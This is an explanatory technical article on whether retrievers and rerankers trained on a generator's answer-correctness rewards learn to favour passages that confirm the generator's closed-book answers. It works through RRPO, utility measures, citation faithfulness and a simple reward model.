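# Self-confirmation risk when a retriever or reranker is trained on its generator's correctness feedback

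## How does a generator's feedback train a retriever or reranker?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model reads passages from a document collection before it answers a question. The model's own knowledge has gaps and errors, and it doesn't cover anything after training. A document collection can include recent news or a company's private files, and its owner can change it at any time without retraining the model.

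*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline from end to end. Software first cuts the documents into passages, often of about a hundred words. For each question, a retriever searches the whole collection and returns a list of candidates. BM25, an old formula that many systems still use, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Dense retrievers convert the question and passage into vectors and compare them, so a paraphrase can match too. A reranker then scores the candidates again, more slowly and more precisely, and the best few go into the prompt of the language model that writes the answer.

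The generator (some papers say "reader") is the language model that answers the question. The selector is the trained component that chooses the generator's passages. It can be a retriever, a reranker, or a search agent that writes its own queries. The candidate pool is the set of passages the selector can choose from for one question. A generator's closed-book answer is the one it gives without any passages, using only what it absorbed in training. Questions it gets right closed-book are known questions for that generator, and the others are unknown. Known questions are common. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested four open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and closed-book accuracy ranged from about 17% on factual questions from Bing's search logs to about 76% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA.

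Many developers now train a retriever or reranker by rewarding it when the generator's answer is correct. This training might teach it to find evidence, but might also teach it self-confirmation, a preference for passages that agree with the generator's closed-book answer whether or not that answer is true.

### Why developers moved away from relevance labels

The older practice is to train on human relevance judgements, in which an assessor reads a question and a passage and marks whether the passage is on topic. Such labels are expensive, and many question sets lack them. *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets, HotpotQA and AmbigNQ, that supply reference answers but no relevance labels for the hundred passages retrieved per question.

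Relevance is also an imperfect target. In *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026) had GPT-4.1 grade whether passages labelled relevant in three scientific and medical test collections contained evidence that helps to answer the question. The share that passed was 63.4% in SciFact, 43.4% in TREC-COVID and 18.6% in NFCorpus. The rest were on topic but held partial evidence at best.

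Whether good evidence helps also depends on the model that reads it. Zhang and colleagues define the utility of a passage d for a given generator as a difference:

utility(d) = accuracy with d − accuracy closed-book

A passage can score zero because the generator cannot use it, or because the generator already answers the question correctly without it. In the second case, accuracy is already at its maximum, so no passage can have positive utility. On Natural Questions (real Google searches) and on the Bing questions, only about half of the passages that human annotators had chosen as the best evidence had positive utility for a given model. Some of the rest could not have had positive utility, however well the annotators chose, because the model already knew the answer. But the models also failed on some questions they did not know, even when given the annotators' passages. The passages that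 did help tended to have lower perplexity, meaning the model could predict their text more easily.

Better selection seems to offer a lot of room for improvement. In *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforced Contrastive Learning*, Zhou and Chen (2025) compared retrievers on Natural Questions. The best single retriever led the generator to a correct answer on 43% of questions, while at least one of the retrievers did so on 77%. Part of that gap comes from having several attempts, but it still leaves plenty of room for a selector that can pick the right attempt beforehand.

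A stricter label is not necessarily a better training signal. When Ghosh and colleagues trained retrievers on their evidence grades, retrieval did not reliably improve. Developers who use the generator's feedback skip the intermediate label. They measure the outcome they care about and train on that.

### Three kinds of feedback

Correctness feedback is a training signal for the retriever or reranker, based on how well the generator answers when given the selected passages. Here, q is the question, d is the selected passages, y is the generator's answer, and a is the reference answer, which the question set lists as correct.

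The plainest way is to mark the answer. The generator writes y, and a program compares it with a:

reward = match(y, a), where y = generator(q, d)

The match score can be exact match, which is 1 if the two strings agree and 0 otherwise, or F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Both are easy to compute but crude, because a correct answer in different words can score 0.

Developers can also use the probability of the reference answer. They give the generator the question, the passages and the reference answer, and read off how likely it was to produce that answer, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word):

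reward = P(a | q, d) = P(a₁ | q, d) × P(a₂ | a₁, q, d) × …

Scoring a passage by the probability the generator gives the right answer takes one pass through the model, whereas writing out an answer takes many. The probability is also a finer signal than whether the written answer is correct, because a passage that raises it from 2% to 20% gets credit even if the generator would still write something else.

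*REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) trained a retriever on a generator's probabilities. It split stretches of text in half, used the first half as the query, and scored each retrieved document by the probability that a GPT-3 model, with that document in its input, gave to the true second half. Training moved the retriever's distribution over those documents towards the one implied by those probabilities, while GPT-3 stayed fixed.

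Marked answers and answer probabilities both require a reference answer for every training question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation*, consider this a serious drawback, because people have to supply those answers and because a retriever trained on one task's answers may not carry over to another task. The frequent claim that these methods need no human annotation is therefore true only for passages.

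The generator's own verdict needs no reference answer. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show a model its answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and reward the probability of "Yes":

reward = log P("Yes" | q, y, "Is the answer correct?")

They used the formula to train a generator, but nothing in it prevents its use on a selector. Existing retrievers have been trained on related judgments about passages. In *ARL2* (2024), a language model scores how well a piece of evidence supports a question as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the retriever is trained on those scores. For their annotations, Zhang and colleagues had a model draft an answer and then pick the passages that were useful for producing it. Having a model grade its own answers raises separate problems, because there is no outside answer to check them against.

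Developers also combine signals, as Zhou and Chen did in 2025 in OpenRAG and later in R3, the system behind the retriever comparison above. In *OpenRAG* (Zhou and Chen, 2025), the generator (Llama 3 8B) first answers each question with each of the top 100 passages separately. A program marks each answer and records the probability of the reference answer. Later in training, the generator no longer writes answers. A new passage counts as good if it gives the reference answer a higher probability than every passage that led to a wrong answer, and as bad if it gives a lower probability than every passage that led to a correct one. Training ignores the cases in between. With one passage per question, average accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points in OpenRAG and by 5.2 in R3.

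Both systems drop every question that the generator answered correctly with all hundred passages or with none of them, so the training set keeps only questions on which the choice of passage changed the result. This bears on self-confirmation because it removes many of the questions that the generator would have answered correctly whatever it read.

### Frozen and co-trained generators

In REPLUG, OpenRAG and R3 the generator is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the selector learns. A co-trained generator learns along with the selector, as in *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026). There, the selector forms sets of evidence from a pool of 25 candidates, and the generator answers ten times from each set. The share of correct answers estimates how likely the generator is to succeed with that set. The selector's reward favours sets with a share near one half, which discourages evidence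 that makes the question either trivial or hopeless. A separate reward trains the generator, with four-fifths of the weight on accuracy and one-fifth on citations.

DynamicRAG (2025) joins the reranker and generator even more closely. According to Wu and colleagues, a single 7-billion-parameter model serves as both.

If the generator is frozen, only the retriever or reranker can adapt, and the generator's closed-book answers stay the same. Training both together lets each adapt to the other, so the reward may rise because the retriever or reranker selects better passages, because the generator reads them better, or because the two have adapted to each other in ways specific to the pair.

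### RRPO, step by step

RRPO (ReRanking Preference Optimization), which Wu and colleagues introduced in April 2026, uses marked answers and a frozen generator. For each training question, BM25 fetches 100 candidate passages. The reranker, a ready-made model with about 0.3 billion parameters, scores each passage, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

The reranker then draws passages one at a time, without replacement. It draws three for HotpotQA, whose questions typically require facts from several documents, and five for AmbigNQ, a set of search questions reworded so that each has a single clear answer. After each draw, the remaining probabilities are scaled up to sum to one. For example, if the first passage drawn had probability 0.4, a passage that started at 0.3 has probability 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 on the next draw. The scores don't change between draws, so the reranker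 rates each passage without regard to those already drawn, and only the reward reflects how the passages work together.

The generator, Qwen2.5-7B, answers after every draw: from one passage, then from two, and so on. Each answer earns

reward = EM + F1 + Hit

where EM is exact match, F1 is the overlap in words, and Hit is +1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the response and −1 if it does not. The total runs from −1 to 3. Suppose the question is who discovered penicillin and the reference answer is "Alexander Fleming". The answer "Alexander Fleming" earns 3. "It was Alexander Fleming" earns 0 + 0.67 + 1, or about 1.67. "Fleming" earns 0 + 0.67 − 1, or about −0.33, although any human marker would accept it.

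A raw reward is hard to interpret, because some questions are easy. RRPO therefore sets it against what the original reranker earns. A fixed copy of that reranker takes its top-scoring passages in order, and the generator answers from those as well. Let rₜ be the reward after the learning reranker's first t picks, and V(sₜ) the reward after the original reranker's first t picks. The signal for each draw is

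δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

with γ = 0.99. RRPO adds to this the signals from later draws, at a discount, and rescales the totals across recent questions to give each draw its credit. The V terms depend only on the question and the original reranker. For a given question, then, what moves the credit up or down is how well the generator answered from the new picks. Reinforcement learning more often trains a second network to predict the reward, but Wu and colleagues found that ineffective here, because the rewards jump between a few values and vary a great deal.

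The update makes draws with positive credit more likely and draws with negative credit less likely. Under the clipping rule of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, moving a draw's probability more than 20% above or below its value under the original reranker brings no further gain. A separate penalty grows as the new reranker's choices drift from the original's.

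Wu and colleagues report these scores, in percent, for the best of the four rerankers they trained, a model called gte:

| What the generator receives | HotpotQA EM | HotpotQA F1 | AmbigNQ EM | AmbigNQ F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages (closed-book) | 17.80 | 26.85 | 3.55 | 17.80 |
| Top passages from BM25 | 24.23 | 35.42 | 20.33 | 32.18 |
| Top passages from the original reranker | 28.24 | 41.23 | 35.51 | 48.55 |
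| Top passages from the reranker after RRPO | 30.03 | 43.22 | 36.56 | 49.67 |

The gain from feedback is 1.99 points of F1 on HotpotQA and 1.12 on AmbigNQ. It is small but unlikely to be noise: the reported standard deviation of the trained results is 0.12 and 0.15 points, and a paired test gives p < 0.01 on both sets. The other three rerankers improved as well, by 0.30 to 2.02 points of F1 on HotpotQA, and so did the answers of generators that had taken no part in the training. Most of the distance from the closed-book score has nothing to do with feedback, however. On AmbigNQ, passages and an ordinary reranker add almost 31 points of F1 before RRPO adds its one. (The number of passages behind the AmbigNQ scores is uncertain. The main text gives five, while an appendix lists the same F1 scores under one.)

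The closed-book exact-match score of 3.55% on AmbigNQ looks too low as a measure of how many questions the generator already knew. The score triples to 10.69% when the model is prompted to reason first, still without passages. Zhang and colleagues measured about 25% closed-book for Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, on Natural Questions, the dataset from which AmbigNQ derives. They counted a response as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it. RRPO's Hit term, which is part of the reward, uses the same looser standard, so the generator may already satisfy it without passages on many questions that exact match counts as unknown.

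### What the reward leaves out

RRPO's reward depends only on the generator's answer and the reference answer, not on how the generator got from the passages to its answer. Take the penicillin question again, with a generator that answers "Alexander Fleming" closed-book. One passage might document the discovery, another might only include Fleming's name in a list of famous scientists, and a third might be about bread mould and never mention him. If the generator writes "Alexander Fleming" after each passage, each earns 3. The comparison with the original reranker does not separate them either, because it compares one choice of passages with another. Unlike utility, RRPO's reward does not subtract the closed-book result.

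Tang and colleagues note that when a model answers a test question correctly, it may have already known the answer or it may have relied on the evidence. The same ambiguity enters a selector's training when the reward is for correct answers alone. Zhou and Chen report that training on feedback raised the accuracy of the generator's answers but can make the retriever worse at ordinary search, which they measure by whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. Such a retriever may have learned what kind of text its generator uses well, or it may have learned which passages leave the generator's existing answer unchanged.

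## What counts as self-confirmation, and how does it differ from using evidence?

A selector that has learned to find evidence will often pick the same passage as one that has learned to agree with its generator. When the generator's closed-book answer is right, a passage that agrees with it also supports the correct answer, so the choice reveals little about what the selector learned. The two selectors should pick different passages when the closed-book answer is wrong and the candidate pool holds both a passage that repeats the error and one that corrects it.

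Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, give an example that suits the purpose. The question is which disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873. The closed-book answer is malaria, and a biographical passage has the correct one, cholera. With three invented passages added, the candidate pool might be:

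- an agreeing passage, from a web page that gives malaria as Tesla's illness in 1873
- the correcting passage, in which Tesla returns to his birthplace, catches cholera and spends nine months in bed
- an on-topic passage without an answer, about his father's promise to send him to engineering school if he recovered
- an off-topic passage about the batteries in Tesla cars

If the selector is self-confirming, it should rank the malaria page above the cholera passage, and the opposite ranking would be evidence against self-confirmation. A selector that puts the father's promise first is probably matching the subject of the question, whether or not the passage answers it, and one that puts the car batteries first has probably matched the word "Tesla". Either choice would leave the answer "malaria" unchanged, as the malaria page would, but these are ordinary search errors and don't show a preference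 for passages that agree with that answer.

A single ranking proves little, because the malaria page may simply share more words with the question. The selector may also have preferred it before any training on feedback. Self-confirmation is a learned preference, so a test has to compare the selector with its earlier self over many questions of this kind. Let C be the share of those questions on which the selector scores the agreeing passage above the correcting one. Self-confirmation predicts that

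C after training on the generator's feedback > C before training

A rise in C could have another cause. For example, training might favour short, plainly worded pages, which might contain more errors. A stricter test is to train a second copy of the selector with a generator that makes different mistakes. If that generator's closed-book answer is typhoid, self-confirmation should make the second selector favour typhoid pages over malaria pages.

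In such a test, a passage should count as agreeing with the closed-book answer only if it implies that answer to the question being asked. Searching the passage for the answer isn't enough. In another of Kortukov and colleagues' examples, the question is who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, and the model's wrong answer is Beyoncé. The passage names Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest, so it corrects the answer, but a simple text search would count it as agreeing. For Llama 2 7B, the wrong closed-book answer appeared in 5% to 28% of the correcting passages, depending on the question set.

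### Useful, redundant and harmful selections

Zhang and colleagues' utility measure, u(d) = Acc(G(q, d)) − Acc(G(q, ∅)), gives a first way to sort the cases. It is the generator's accuracy with passage d minus its closed-book accuracy. On a single question, each accuracy is 1 or 0, so u can be +1, 0 or −1.

The table applies the formula to the Tesla passages for two generators, one whose closed-book answer is "malaria" and one whose closed-book answer is "cholera". We assume that each generator adopts the answer its passage supports, and keeps its closed-book answer if the passage supports none.

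| Selected passage | Closed-book answer wrong ("malaria") | Closed-book answer right ("cholera") |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria page | Agrees, u = 0. Harmful: the error stays and gains a source | Disagrees, u = −1. Harmful: a right answer turns wrong |
| Cholera passage | Disagrees, u = +1. Useful: the answer is corrected | Agrees, u = 0. Redundant for accuracy |
| Father's promise | No answer either way, u = 0 | No answer either way, u = 0 |
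| Car batteries | No answer either way, u = 0 | No answer either way, u = 0 |

Real cases don't always fit this pattern. A passage that changes the answer from "malaria" to "typhoid" has no utility if both are wrong. A generator that can already answer correctly may disregard a false passage, so u is 0 rather than −1. A passage that agrees with a correct answer can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues found that even passages chosen by annotators sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on questions the generator could already answer.

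The formula captures well when a passage fills a gap in a generator's knowledge. The same cholera passage scores +1 for one generator and 0 for the other, a difference that a relevance label can't show.

Zero covers very different situations, however. When the generator already answers "malaria", the malaria page and the page about car batteries both score 0, yet the malaria page also leaves the user with an apparent source for a false answer. Nor does the formula register that a better passage was available. One can add that by subtracting the utility of the selected passage from the highest utility in the pool:

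missed utility = max u(d′) − u(d), over all passages d′ in the pool

For the generator that starts from "malaria", choosing the malaria page misses 1 − 0 = 1. For the one that starts from "cholera", choosing the cholera passage misses 0 − 0 = 0. This measure distinguishes a missed correction from harmless redundancy, but it gives the malaria page and the car battery passage the same score. Detecting self-confirmation requires checking both what a passage supports and how it affects accuracy.

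The formula also scores passages one at a time. A question may need one passage to identify a person and another to give that person's birthplace, and each may have no utility alone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point out that a passage can also be valuable for reasons other than accuracy, such as grounding an answer in a source or giving people reason to trust it. The cholera passage doesn't improve the accuracy of a generator that already answers "cholera", but a person can use it to check the answer.

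The value of checking a claim against a passage depends on how the selector chose the passage. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, argue that a passage that agrees with a claim does not confirm it if the claim did not come from that passage. This is too strong as a general rule, because a birth register confirms a date of birth whether or not the generator read it. The argument is much stronger when a person or program picked the passage because it agreed with the claim.

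Suppose, as an invented example, that the pool contains an agreeing passage for 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. A selector that always picks an agreeing passage when there is one will show support at those same rates, so seeing support multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 95/60, or about 1.6. If a selector that weighs the evidence shows support for 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, seeing support multiplies the odds by 4.5. Self-confirmation can therefore weaken a user's check even on questions where the answer is right.

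### Selector failures and generator failures

When the system wrongly answers "malaria", either the selector or the generator may be at fault. Suppose the selector supplied only the malaria page, but the same generator answers "cholera" when given the cholera passage. The generator can use a correction and the selector failed to provide one, so a better selector would fix the error. If the selector did supply the cholera passage and the generator still answered "malaria", the generator answered from memory, and a better selector would not help.

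*Failing to Falsify* (2026), a study of language models that form and test hypotheses, makes a similar distinction between confirmation bias in how a model selects evidence and bias in how it interprets evidence it already has.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, show the two failures in different models. The models searched small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so they could not rely on memorised answers. In some runs, the user added a wrong guess to the question and asked the model to check it. The researchers recorded whether the model's searches returned any document with evidence against the guess, whether the model opened one, and what it finally answered.

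With the wrong guess in the question, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly failed to find the correction. Its accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, and the share of runs in which its searches returned any counter-evidence fell by 41 points. In the 66 runs where Sol did open counter-evidence, it never adopted the guess. GLM-5 found the correction but often failed to use it. Its searches returned counter-evidence as often as before, and it opened that evidence almost as often, but its accuracy still fell by 21 points. In a quarter of the runs where it had opened counter-evidence, its answer still repeated the guess.

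This is evidence that the failures can occur separately, but it is only indirect evidence about self-confirmation, because Xiao and Yu did not train a selector on feedback and the wrong answer came from the user, to whom the models may partly have been deferring. The one-sided searching may also be a result of keyword matching. GPT-5.6 Luna, which showed the same pattern as Sol, more often put the guessed name into its queries, and a keyword search favours documents that contain that name.

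Kortukov and colleagues isolated the generator by always giving it a real passage containing the correct answer. On questions they had answered wrongly closed-book, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B kept their original answer only 0.1% to 6.2% of the time. The rate rose when the prompt also contained the wrong answer. On Natural Questions, Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer 1.4% of the time with the passage alone, and 12.5% of the time when the researchers added that answer below the passage under the words "Unrelated text".

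*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) reports a similar contrast. Language models readily dropped their closed-book answer when given only evidence against it, but strongly tended to keep it when also given evidence for it. The models tested are old, and newer ones may handle conflicting evidence better. The result still matters because most systems pass several passages to the generator. A selector that includes the cholera passage might undo its effect by also including the malaria page.

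### Supporting an answer and causing it

Many systems ask the generator to cite its passages, but these citations don't reliably show which passages it used, as Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) explain in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. For the citation to be faithful, the document must also be among those the model retrieved and have had a causal effect on the statement.

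Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document. It may also have generated the answer from what it learned in training and then searched for a matching document, which they call post-rationalisation. The answer and the citation are identical in both cases, so checking the citation against the document cannot distinguish them.

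In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode, even though the passage about Ledger was still available. In similar tests on Wikipedia-based questions, the citation moved to the altered passage for roughly one cited sentence in seven. The selection of passages was otherwise fixed, so the fault is in the generator. Khan and Bhuyan concede that this may not always be a fault, because the altered passage does contain the added words and a model told to cite its passages could be following instructions.

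*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sources that corroborate an output from sources that contribute to it, a distinction that applies to passages whether or not the generator cites them. A corroborating source supports the output, and would do so equally well if a different model had written the same words. Whether a source contributes depends on the particular model and on what would have happened without the source. That paper defines contribution for training data. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to text in the prompt, where one can remove a passage and measure how much less likely the response becomes.

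In the Tesla example, the generator uses the cholera passage faithfully when the passage changes its answer from "malaria" to "cholera", because the passage both corroborates the new answer and contributes to it. If the generator reads about the father's promise and wrongly concludes that Tesla had tuberculosis, the passage has contributed to an answer it does not corroborate. The malaria page corroborates "malaria" but need not contribute to it, since the generator would have given that answer anyway. A self-confirming selector would tend to produce corroboration without contribution, but so would a good selector if the generator could already answer "cholera" without the passage.

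Low contribution is therefore hard to interpret. A passage may score low because it is irrelevant or because the model has already learned its contents, as Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They kept the passages the same and changed the model's knowledge, ranking the passages by contribution for a base model and for a version fine-tuned on some of the material. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 across four scoring methods, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

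A generator may also use a passage that it does not need. Abbas and colleagues examined 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages, so removing the passages would not have changed the answer. When they replaced the relevant fact in the passages with a false one, the model followed the false version in 191 cases. Most of these passages had no utility under the formula, yet the model's answer depended on their content.

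## Can rewarding correct answers teach a selector to agree with a frozen generator?

Rewarding correct answers can, in principle, teach a selector to agree with a frozen generator. The risk is greatest when the generator can already answer most questions correctly without retrieved passages and the selector often mistakes a wrong passage for a right one. A small mathematical model makes this precise. Its numbers are invented for illustration and its assumptions are simplified, but researchers have measured some of the quantities in it.

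### When agreement pays better than evidence

Suppose the selector picks one passage per question, and every passage in the pool gives some answer. Let

- k be the generator's closed-book accuracy
- f be the chance that the generator follows the passage (otherwise it keeps its closed-book answer)
- t be the chance that a truth-seeking selector picks a correct passage rather than a distractor, meaning a passage that gives a wrong answer

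An agreeing selector always picks a passage that repeats the closed-book answer. The generator gives that answer whether or not it follows the passage, so the average reward is k. With a truth-seeking selector, the generator keeps its closed-book answer with probability 1 − f, and is then right with probability k. With probability f it adopts the passage's answer, which is right with probability t. So:

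reward for agreement = k

reward for truth-seeking = k(1 − f) + ft

The truth-seeking selector is ahead by f(t − k). If f is zero, the choice of passage makes no difference. Otherwise, the truth-seeking selector wins exactly when t is greater than k, and f affects only the size of the gap.

For a generator with k = 0.6 and f = 0.9, a truth-seeking selector that finds the correct passage 80% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.78, compared with 0.60 for agreement. If the truth-seeking selector finds the correct passage only half the time, it earns 0.51, so agreement earns more even though it never corrects an error.

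Agreeing with the generator becomes a more competitive strategy for the selector as the generator's closed-book accuracy rises. Zhang, Bi and colleagues measured closed-book accuracies from 17% to 76%. At 17%, almost any competent selector would do better by looking for evidence, but at 76% it would have to find the correct passage more than three times in four to do better. RRPO's generator had low closed-book scores, so the selector had less to gain from agreement.

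Agreeing with the generator isn't always a mistake. Suppose the pool holds one passage that agrees with the closed-book answer and one that contradicts it, and exactly one of them is right. Let p be the probability that the agreeing passage is right, given everything the selector can detect, and let f be the probability that the generator follows a passage that contradicts its closed-book answer. Picking the agreeing passage gives an expected reward of p, and picking the other gives (1 − f)p + f(1 − p), which is lower by f(2p − 1). The selector with the highest expected reward therefore picks the agreeing passage whenever p is above one half. This is reasonable if the generator's memory is good and the passages are hard to judge, though it still makes the passage less useful to a person checking the answer.

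Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove a related result about generators. If a generator uses a fixed rule to choose between its context and its memory, its score changes linearly with the share of contexts that are right. Following the context wins when most contexts are right, and trusting memory wins when most are wrong. The truth-seeking reward above is linear in the same way, with t as the share of passages that are right.

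### Which questions teach agreement

The overall averages combine opposite results for known and unknown questions. On known questions, agreement always earns 1, while truth-seeking earns f(1 − t) less because distractors sometimes change the generator's right answer to a wrong one. On unknown questions, agreement earns nothing and truth-seeking earns ft. In the first example (t = 0.8), after weighting by how common each kind of question is, truth-seeking loses 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.108 on known questions and gains 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288 on unknown ones. With t = 0.5, the loss is 0.27 and the gain is only 0.18.

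The table gives the expected reward for each type of passage when f = 0.9. It also includes passages that give no answer, which we assume for now don't change the generator's closed-book answer.

| Selected passage | Known question | Unknown question |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct answer | 1 | 0.9 |
| Repeats a wrong closed-book answer | cannot occur | 0 |
| Gives some other wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 |
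| Gives no answer | 1 | 0 |

When the generator already answers a question correctly closed-book, the reward penalises only passages that make it change that answer. A selector can avoid this penalty by learning to recognise false claims or to avoid passages that contradict the generator's answer.

Known questions without distractors teach nothing at all. If a selector turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, as RRPO's does, and picks one passage, the expected update to a passage's score is proportional to

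(probability of picking it) × (its reward − the average reward for that question)

When every passage leads to a correct answer, each reward equals the average and every update is zero. A known question might instead have three passages that the selector is equally likely to pick: one correct, one with no answer and one distractor. If their rewards are 1, 1 and 0.1, the average is 0.7 and the updates are +0.1, +0.1 and −0.2, so the passage with no answer gains as much as the correct one.

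The Tesla question pushes the other way for a generator that answers "malaria". The cholera passage earns 0.9, while the malaria page and the father's promise earn 0. The updates are +0.2 for the cholera passage and −0.1 for each of the others. As long as the reference answer is right, no question rewards the selector for confirming a false closed-book answer. (An outdated reference answer could do so, if the generator's knowledge is out of date in the same way.)

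The harm must therefore come from generalisation. A selector that learns on known questions to avoid contradicting the generator may do the same on unknown ones, where the correct passage contradicts the generator. Training on unknown questions counteracts this only when the pool contains a correct passage, the selector sometimes picks it, and the generator follows it. If any of these conditions fails, as can happen when the pool is full of plausible errors, every passage tried earns 0 and the question does nothing to correct the selector.

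### How could a selector guess what the generator would say?

RRPO's reranker scores each passage using only the question and the passage, without the generator's closed-book answer. Memorising the generator's answers to the training questions would not help it with new ones. To agree with the generator on a new question, it would have to infer the generator's likely answer from the question and passage.

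Shared pretraining could make such agreement possible. Modern retrievers and rerankers usually start from language models trained on text that may largely overlap with the generator's training data. One of the rerankers that Wu and colleagues trained, Qwen3-reranker-0.6B, comes from the same model family as their generator, Qwen2.5-7B. If both models learned the same error, both could favor a passage that repeats it.

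The popularity of a subject is another cue. Language models know more about famous people and places than about obscure ones, so a selector can partly predict from the question whether the generator knows the answer. For a famous subject, it might learn to choose the passage that names the person best known in connection with it. This would usually work, and it would earn full reward whenever the generator knows the answer. It would fail when the generator seems likely to know the answer but doesn't, as with the Super Bowl question to which the model wrongly answered "Beyoncé". If self-confirmation arises this way, it should do the most damage on popular misconceptions.

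A passage's wording may also affect whether a generator follows it. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) compared passages written by language models with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, in cases where the model-written passage was wrong and the retrieved one was right. On TriviaQA, the model-written passages had about twice as much word overlap with the question (0.37 against 0.18). The more a model-written passage's similarity to the question exceeded the retrieved passage's, the more likely the generators were to follow it. A selector trained on feedback from such a generator could learn to favour fluent text that mirrors the question. If model-written web pages also repeat errors common among models, the selector would favour those errors even if it had learned nothing about any one generator's closed-book answers.

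All three routes are plausible but unproven. They would also tend to teach a selector to agree with errors that many models share. A second selector trained with a different generator, as in the malaria and typhoid example, might then differ only slightly from the first, even though both had become worse at finding corrections.

### Why subtracting the closed-book score may not help

In ordinary policy-gradient training, subtracting the generator's closed-book score from the reward does not change which passage the selector learns to favour. Rewarding utility instead of correctness in this way therefore does not remedy self-confirmation.

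Let π(d|q) be the probability that the selector picks passage d for question q, and let R(q, d) be the reward. The expected gradient is the sum of ∇π(d|q) × R(q, d) over all passages in the pool. Now subtract any number b(q) that depends only on the question:

Σ ∇π(d|q) × [R(q, d) − b(q)] = Σ ∇π(d|q) × R(q, d) − b(q) × ∇ Σ π(d|q)

The probabilities π(d|q) always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero and the last term is zero too. For the known question with three passages, subtracting a closed-book score of 1 changes the rewards to 0, 0 and −0.9. Their average is now −0.3, but the updates are still +0.1, +0.1 and −0.2.

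Likewise, RRPO's baseline, the reward earned by the original reranker's picks, makes training less noisy but doesn't change which passage is favoured.

The proof covers the expected gradient of the plain method. PPO's clipping rule treats positive and negative credit differently, so a baseline can affect how far a given update goes. Some methods also rescale the rewards. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), which trains a generator to fall back on its memory when passages mislead it, samples several answers to a question and computes

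credit = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation + a small constant)

If all the answers to a question are right or all are wrong, each gets zero credit. Otherwise, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much the question counts relative to others, but not which of its answers get more credit. The same would be true of passages if a developer applied the formula to a selector.

The closed-book score does matter when developers use it to decide which questions or passages to train on. Dropping every question that the generator answers correctly closed-book removes the whole "known" column from the table above, and with it the examples that penalize contradicting the generator. The filter in OpenRAG and R3 removes only the known questions that provide no training signal. It keeps any known question with at least one successful distractor, and a selector can learn from these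 questions to avoid contradiction.

The threshold for labelling a passage "good" matters for a similar reason. If the generator only has to answer correctly after reading the passage, then both the account of the discovery and the passage about bread mould are good for the penicillin question. If the passage must have positive utility, neither is good, because the generator already knew the answer. A selector trained only on passages with positive utility would never learn from that question.

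### How often does a generator follow its passage?

The model above used a single value of f, and 0.9 is realistic for current generators that read one passage. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five language models 450 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people and creative works of varying fame. He first recorded each model's closed-book answer, then put a confident sentence with a different answer before the question, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the actual director was Gus Trikonis). In another version, the model gave its closed-book answer in an earlier turn of the conversation before seeing the contradicting sentence. In a further test on 100 of the questions, the model received an instruction to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

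| Generator | Closed-book accuracy (k), % | Follows the sentence (f), % | Follows it after first giving its own answer, % | Follows it when told to use its own knowledge, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

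If the simple model held, a truth-seeking selector would beat one that agrees with the generator on these questions once it found the correct passage at least 40% to 62% of the time, depending on the generator. The last column shows that f depends on the prompt as much as on the generator, so a developer who changes the prompt's instructions could change how strongly the reward responds to the selector's choices.

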